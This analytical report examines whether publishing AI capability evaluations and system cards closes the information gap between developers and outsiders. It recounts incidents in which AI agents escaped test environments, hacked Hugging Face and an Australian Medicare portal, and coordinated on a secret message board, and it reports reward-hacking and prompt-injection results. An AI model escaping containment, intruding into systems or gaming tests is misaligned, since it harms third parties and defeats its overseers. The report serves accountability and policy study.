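# Published AI capability evaluations as a remedy for the information gap between developers and the public

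## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer's staff see all the results. Outsiders, meaning anyone without access to the developer's internal models and records (such as legislators, journalists, academics and critics), mostly see what the developer decides to publish. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed that developers publish the results of these tests, so that outsiders have evidence to argue from.

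The proposal addresses what economists call an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily obtain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts worked on, lists among these facts the data a company used for training, the safety problems its staff met during development and the model's performance on internal tests. The report treats this gap as separate from the scientific difficulty of testing AI. Policymakers would still lack the measurements even if researchers knew exactly how to measure a model.

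The speed of AI progress itself became an example in the autumn of 2026. Someone who plotted the scores of Anthropic's public models could reasonably argue, as Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the company was improving its models about as fast as before, apart from one jump. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They estimated that scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

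### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed amount of computing power, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In Anthropic's biological threat testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts worked through research scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders nonetheless estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for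 the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Those 15 days are a guess about what people would have managed alone. An uplift study measures this by having some people attempt a task with the model and others without it (with only an internet connection, say). The difference between their results is the uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a trial of this kind that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, on acquiring biological weapons.

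A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but acknowledges some uncertainty about this. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company may go ahead if its model is below such a threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safety measures are in place.

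Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and other measures that stop users from reaching some of a model's capabilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everybody, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted individuals and organisations.

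Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. A tester who gives a model one attempt at a hacking problem learns less than one who allows it fifty attempts and a command line. A low score after weak elicitation may mean only that the tester didn't try hard enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign in simulation.

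A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Companies also call it a "model card" or "model report", and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats all of these as one kind of document. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, the model's biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. Google divides the material between documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, it published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, by Mowshowitz's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

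### What a developer knows before release

The developer has scores for the model without its safeguards, which nobody can obtain from the public product. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several variants with the same underlying model that differed only in their protections. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the outer layer of filters switched off, which rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time. A member of the public who tried the same requests on the finished product would presumably have been refused, and could not have learned that a layer of protection had been missing a few weeks earlier. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for publishing scores both with and without safeguards,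 and uses a small demonstration to support the point that looking at only one of them hides important risks.

Developers also have the results of uplift studies. These studies are expensive, and an outsider who could afford one could run it only on the released model, with its safeguards in place.

Developers also know more than outsiders about the tests a model fails. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders know this general reason, but not how often the model overstepped or what it did. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) had worsened during development and that it had adjusted the models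 in response. Mowshowitz quotes this disclosure with approval in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The information gap is widest for models that the public cannot use. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. When METR's researchers examined Anthropic, they found three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October 2026. On average, employees who used the strongest one estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This self-reported figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves caution, but no outsider could have produced even this estimate. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before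 public deployment* (2025) therefore argues for evaluating models and disclosing the results before release.

### From a test run to a published card

Before anyone drafts a model card, the developer's staff decide which dangers to look for, which tests to run, and which version of the model to test, with what safeguards and how much elicitation. The choice of version matters because the tested model can differ in capability from the released one. According to Mowshowitz, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early relative that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

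Outside testers work to the developer's timetable. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received revised versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model, with its system card, on November 17, and SecureBio published its own summary on December 2. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for clarity on how long outside testers had, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose.

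Someone at the company then has to judge whether the model has crossed the thresholds, because the scores alone do not settle it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mostly decides well, but he complains that it gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and he asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without a cut-off fixed in advance, a reader of the card learns the verdict and part of the evidence, but cannot work out how the company got from the evidence to the verdict.

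A model card leaves out most of the evaluation record. Samadi observes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that no card could reproduce every test and internal argument, so its writers reduce a long run of trials to a sentence saying that the model has or has not reached a given level. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, and found weak reporting of sample test questions and detailed elicitation conditions in every one. A critic would want these details first, to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

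Anthropic also removes what it considers too sensitive to publish. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, has a private version and a redacted public one. METR's reviewers read the private version for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could strike any non-public information from that report, but the evaluators kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether their findings depended on what was removed. They published their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

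Finally, the developer chooses when to publish the system card, usually on the day the model is released, though some cards have come weeks late and some not at all. The developer can also change the text afterwards. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures and the stated setting at which Fable had done best on one benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models lists these corrections at the front.

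Except where a law now requires disclosure, the developer makes the final decision at each of these points, and its own policy may not commit it to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one company's framework, in which the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The company decides what to share, and it does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it releases a model.

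### Where system cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, proposed the model card as a short standard document that would let people compare models on ethical and inclusive grounds as well as accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues already intended cards to help policymakers work out what to ask about a model. The proposed card had nine sections, including training data, metrics and ethical considerations, and the two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022), neither of which could have hurt many people.

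Meta began publishing System Cards in 2022, starting with one on how Instagram ranks its feed, because a card about a model leaves out much of the product around it (Samadi, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). In its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI shifted the focus to danger. It described how outside experts had tested an early version of the model for harmful abilities, and compared some of that version's answers with those of the released version.

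In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", which left unclear when the reports were due. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, urged developers to release more information. It said that some should be public and that sensitive material might go only to trusted groups, including government.

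### The argument for publishing, in five premises

Public arguments for disclosure usually make one general point, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* collects several versions of it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, wants "more transparency in managing AI risks". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who became a White House adviser on AI, call transparency "the key to making AI go well", because a society cannot deliberate about rules for AI when neither the public nor many experts know what companies are building. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy stresses that transparency is a light measure, because it provides the information needed to check companies' claims without dictating what companies do.

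Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Developers hold facts about their models that the public needs.
2. Outsiders cannot get those facts any other way.
3. Published results reach the people who make decisions and inform what they decide.
4. What developers publish is representative enough that a reader can infer from it what the model can really do.
5. Outsiders can tell whether the published results are right.

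The argument depends on all five premises, but some would do more damage than others if false. If outsiders could learn as much by testing the released product, publication would be unnecessary. If no legislator or journalist used system cards, publication would be harmless but mostly pointless. A selective or mistaken report is worse than either, because readers may trust a model more after reading it. The California report calls transparency about pre-release tests vital, but also warns that people may take the tests as assurances of safety.

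Few people dispute that developers know things the public ought to know, but developers may not know enough themselves, and publishing evaluations cannot pass on knowledge they lack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that a hostile state might elicit far more from a model than any company's testers do, though it adds that such a state may find it easier to do the work itself as long as models do not much exceed human ability. Transformer quotes an analyst who reviewed the biological tests for OpenAI's o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's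 own definition of high risk. The analyst added, "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either."

One objection to the claim that outsiders have no other route is that anyone can use a released model, and many people spend their days trying to break one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) replies that this outside work has value, but that external information is often misleading and developers may keep some dangerous systems in-house or give only some customers access to them. This reply seems right for unreleased models and for abilities behind safeguards, but less obviously right for everything else.

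Bengio and colleagues note that governments and companies already base some major release decisions partly on evaluations. But a legislator will struggle to compare two model cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

The last two premises draw the heaviest criticism. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching which older model it compared Gemini 4 Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. Such a comparison could mislead readers even if every number in it were correct. Wildeford objects to how results are checked, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded part of this in his November 2026 reply to METR's report, which ETV Bharat's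 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them on the grounds that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster.

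## Whether outsiders have any other view of a model

The case for publishing evaluations depends on the claim that outsiders can't otherwise learn what a model can do, which is not literally true. Anyone can use a released model, and anyone with enough hardware can run a downloadable one. In July 2026 the public even learned of an unreleased OpenAI model, because it had broken into another company's systems. But each of these channels gives only a partial view of a model, and how much it shows depends largely on how much access the developer has allowed.

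### Testing a released model

Most people use a frontier model through a chat page or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Outsiders can use either to check whether the model refuses a dangerous request, whether a jailbreak gets around the refusal, or whether the model cheats on a task.

Public testing can be large. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, using instructions hidden in material the models were reading. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and concealed it from the user. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts.

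A model's refusal to explain a hacking technique is harder to interpret than a successful attack, because the user usually can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated the July break-in, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' guardrails blocked some requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on their own servers. Anyone who judged the commercial models by those refusals would have underrated them. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies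 say* reports.

Testing a model without its filters requires the developer's permission, even if the tester is a rival developer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models, for which each had given the other special access with relaxed filters. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that, with the filters relaxed, several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, complied fairly readily with requests for misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for biological weapons. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

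### Testing a downloadable model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. These open-weight models give outsiders by far the best view. A tester can retrain the model to stop refusing, connect it to any tools, read all the text it generates and let it attempt a task a thousand times. The developer can't watch the tests, add a filter or withdraw access.

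Outsiders who test an open-weight model still don't get the developer's internal test results or a full record of the training data, and they may not be able to afford an uplift study. They also get access only after release. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them, so an outsider who finds a dangerous ability the next day can warn people but can't prevent the release. Publishing evaluation results beforehand would let critics object while the developer could still change its decision.

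Tests on open-weight models reveal little about closed ones, except that if an open-weight model can do something dangerous, the best closed models can probably do it too.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Individual outsiders' tests are scattered and hard to compare. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the public Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs the same tests on many frontier models. Its 17 benchmarks cover areas including chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, data protection and bias. The company developed 12 of them with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also licenses the results so that others can examine and cite them.

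One benchmark, run by Gray Swan, measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. That is a fifth of one scenario, so Gray Swan presumably ran each of them several times. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best models, which doesn't quite match the press figures, but readers can look for the reason in the published results.

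Google did much better than Nvidia at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

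These percentages depend on the limit of 15 attacks. Under the simplifying assumption that attacks are independent and each has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. Argon's 2.3% then implies a *p* of about 0.16%, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might do better by learning from failures. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

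Gray Swan is independent of the developers in its public work, but it also offers them private testing. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises services that include comparing successive versions of a model and different safeguard settings, so some of the companies Gray Swan ranks may be its customers. Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 benchmarks, also makes some of the ranked models, though its Nemotron came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership didn't lead to leniency there.

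Paying developers can also have Gray Swan privately test versions that the public will never use, which the public tracker can't cover. The tracker's reported figures are for released models, and they were published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the benchmarks measure how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold up, which matters a great deal to a business choosing a model. A legislator worried about biological weapons needs to know how much a model could help someone if its safeguards were removed, and the tracker can provide only part of that information for a closed model.

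### What stays inside the company

Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, the developer's own use of its models, versions of closed models without safeguards, and the raw reasoning text of closed models.

When Anthropic was testing an early version of Mythos in 2026, a researcher urged the model to escape from a sealed test computer and find a way to message the researcher. The model did so, then went further by building a multi-step exploit that gave it broad access to the internet. Metz recounts this in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, drawing on Anthropic's own description. Because Anthropic hadn't released the model, nobody outside the company could have run the experiment without its permission.

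Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain evidence that the answer leaves out, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that raw, unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show to users, and suggests that a second model could summarise it for them. Users who see only a summary can't check what it left out.

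### Leaks and press reports

Employees know about all four, and some of them talk to journalists. Leaks can reveal decisions and dates that no test of a model could, but seldom with enough context to interpret them.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, for example, summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI confirmed to Hugging Face that its models were behind the break-in only about ten days after it happened. According to the summary, the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. The interval was about right, but on its own it looks like ten days of concealment, though OpenAI's later timeline suggests that for most of that time the company hadn't realised its models were responsible.

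A whistleblower can supply documents as well as dates, at some risk to his or her career. Outsiders still depend on the employee having seen the right evidence and chosen a fair sample of it. Leaks can expose a developer's false statements, but they do not replace regular reports of test results.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

Sometimes a model does something in the real world that people notice. The incidents of 2026 show who could see what, and how soon.

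Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. The models were working as agents, taking actions with software tools over many steps. They got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI had never released did most of this.

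Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and told the public on July 16. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but it didn't know who the attacker was. It first guessed that it was a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Gokmen, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*, 2026).

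OpenAI didn't know either, and when Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found on July 19 that its agents had attacked software inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

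OpenAI's first statement didn't specify what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that technology executives asked for more, including how the model had "rationalize[d] its behavior", and that OpenAI promised a report but gave no date. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on July 28. At that point, outsiders were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agent had escaped, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

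OpenAI revealed on August 5 that its agents had coordinated on a secret message board, and it published a report on August 26. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, which covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its own machines, but outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn which models were involved, what safeguards they had and how they got out.

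An earlier breach came to light later because the victim hadn't noticed it. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed a government inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the message the following afternoon.

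On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which mentioned the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which may account for the omission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them two days before the announcement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also ordered an inquiry into why the government's systems had missed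 the breach.

The public therefore learned of the attack on Hugging Face three days after it ended, and of the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record for at least 43 of those 97 days. The last 14 days of the delay came from the Australian government, which spent some of them checking the email and passing it to more senior people. Much of the detailed chronology emerged only in November, when a minister released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

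An incident is strong evidence that a model can do something, because the model did it against real defences. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or what else it could do. Outsiders also can't count incidents that no victim detects. The Medicare breach would have gone undetected if OpenAI hadn't searched its own records and sent the email.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

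Models inside the company caused both breaches, so it matters what developers publish about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures. It focuses on models that do "privileged tasks" for the developer, such as writing the code that trains new models, generating training data or evaluating other models. These include models that customers can also use, because the risk comes from the access and autonomy a model has inside the company. A misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successor.

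The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities.** Developers would publish scores on a few benchmarks of AI research and engineering, explain how internal models relate to public ones, and say what share of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones. Outsiders could use the scores to spot sudden jumps. A growing internal share would suggest that the company was automating more of its research.
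- **Usage.** Developers would list the tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering and how much of their work on the training process a human expert reviews. These facts indicate how much damage an accident could do before anyone noticed.
- **Safety mitigations.** Developers would describe how they monitor the models and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool the monitors.
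- **Governance.** Developers would state which uses they forbid, roughly how many employees have access, and how the company responds when a model misbehaves.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies start by reporting four items that would take little effort: the behaviours they watch for and how they plan to respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, the mitigations in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer this to a chapter in the system card, which may leave out internal work unrelated to the model being released. Incidents would need to be reported faster, because a 90-day cycle would allow a delay as long as the 84 days OpenAI took to tell Australia.

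Charnock and colleagues also take the drawbacks of disclosure seriously. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and evidence that one company was shifting resources to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Details of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. A company that expects to publish what it finds may also investigate less thoroughly. For most of these problems, they propose publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. This seems sensible, but the public would get the less informative part, and for now they would let the companies decide what to withhold.

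The harder problem is that a company could understate the risks without anyone outside knowing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can hold against them later. That record deters them only if outsiders eventually learn the truth, and for internal models they often learn it through the company itself, as they did in Australia.

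### Where the claim holds

The public learns about internal models almost entirely from what is published. Victims and leakers occasionally reveal something about them, but neither can provide a measure of what the models can do. The public has little more access to restricted models such as Mythos, which only vetted users can test. Outsiders can observe the everyday behaviour of a model behind a public interface, but they depend on publication to learn about its raw reasoning and its full ability without safeguards. Once a model's weights are available to download, outsiders can test its abilities themselves, though they still can't see the developer's training records and internal tests.

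| State of the model | Outsiders' own tests | Independent trackers | Leaks and whistleblowers | Incidents | Is publication the only view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | None without the developer's permission | None | Occasional, hard to check | The victim sees the damage but may not know which model did it | Almost entirely |
| Restricted | Vetted users only | Only if the developer allows access | Occasional, hard to check | Users or victims may report them | Mostly |
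| Released behind an interface | Yes, with safeguards on | Yes, after release | Can reveal results from before release | Users or victims may report them | Only for ability without safeguards and raw reasoning |
| Downloadable | Yes, and testers can remove the safeguards | Yes, after release | Can reveal training data and internal tests | Hard to trace, because anyone can run the model | No, except for the developer's own records |

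## How scientific assessments use published results

Scientists who assess AI risks for governments are mostly outsiders too, so they rely on what developers publish to learn what a closed model can do without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses such evidence in many places. Readers can trace nearly every claim in its section on biological and chemical risks to a source.

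Governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 started the series to give policymakers a common summary of the science. According to Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content. Civil society groups reviewed a draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Which claims rest on company documents

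Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference they class as "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published the paper or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Their section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 sources, and 18 (22%) carry the asterisk. Eight of the 18 are system cards or model cards: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google.

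The 22% understates how much the section relies on developers. Many of the 81 sources concern other matters, such as AI in medicine, specialised tools for designing proteins, or the screening of DNA orders. In the two subsections on what general-purpose models can contribute to a weapon, 7 of the 17 references (including chart sources) carry the asterisk. The 22% also counts each source only once, although the section cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 eight times.

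| Claim in the section | Sources cited for it |
|---|---|
| Developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons | Five company cards |
| Models can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors | Five company cards and two outside papers |
| Novices can find and make sense of relevant information faster with a model than with internet searches | The Claude Opus 4 card alone |
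| Models without safeguards gave substantial help in a weapons-acquisition test | The Claude Opus 4 card alone |
| The best models approach or exceed expert scores on a range of benchmarks | Four company cards |
| OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols | One outside paper |
| Researchers have got round models' filters | Two outside papers |
| Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards | One outside survey |

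Outside evidence is strongest where outsiders could do the work themselves. Researchers can ask a public model virology questions, try to get past its filters, or check whether a biology tool has safeguards. But the claims about what people achieve with an unrestricted model are supported by only one company document.

The asterisk shows who produced a source but not whether anyone else checked it. It also misses some industry involvement. The section cites two documents from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include the major AI developers, and neither has an asterisk because the Forum isn't a for-profit company.

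### The chart of models against experts

One chart in the section plots the best score any model had achieved over time on tests that resemble tasks in weapons development, as a percentage of what experts achieved. The lines approach or pass 100% on a range of tests. The chart's listed sources are OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It therefore combines scores from three companies, which may have prompted their models differently and given them different tools.

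When scores are scaled to expert performance, a model can reach 100% while getting most questions wrong. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, a model has to pick every correct statement about a laboratory problem and none of the wrong ones. Experts averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic, so a model could match them while getting more than three in four questions wrong.

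Anthropic considers this test saturated, meaning that it no longer helps show whether a new model is dangerous, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* seems to require a near-perfect score for saturation, and counts the same test as unsaturated. By either standard, most of the public question-and-answer tests are saturated. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below expert level on them in early 2023 and soon came close to full marks.

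The chart's scores come from companies, but this probably matters little because outsiders can run many of these tests on released models. Lennart Justen, whose results Epoch AI used, also found that models outperformed experts on hard biology benchmarks. The weak point is the assumption that a model with a high score would help a dangerous person succeed, which only an experiment with people can test.

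### Anthropic's uplift trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran such an experiment to find out whether the model needed the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections. These are stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon.

The participants were contractors from the firms SepalAI and Mercor. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. Other participants could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, along with its extended thinking mode and research tool. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the main steps. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, explains on its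 web page that Anthropic chose this control group to compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

The control group scored an average of 25% (± 13 percentage points), compared with 63% (± 13) for participants with Claude Opus 4 and 42% (± 11) for those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic divides each model group's score by the control group's to get an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant, with or without a model, had what Anthropic calls "critical failures".

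Anthropic had worked out in advance that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out the need for the stronger protections, and released the model with them as a precaution.

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so with a control group at 25%, the ratio could not have exceeded 4 and the raw gain could not have exceeded 0.75. If Anthropic applied its cut-offs directly to these scores, as its reporting suggests, no result could have reached the upper cut-off, which it associated with significant additional risk. The trial could therefore only have cleared a model or left the question open.

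The groups were also small, and Anthropic doesn't define the plus-or-minus figures in its account of the trial. If they are standard deviations, and each group had about nine people, the gap between 63% and 25% is around six standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

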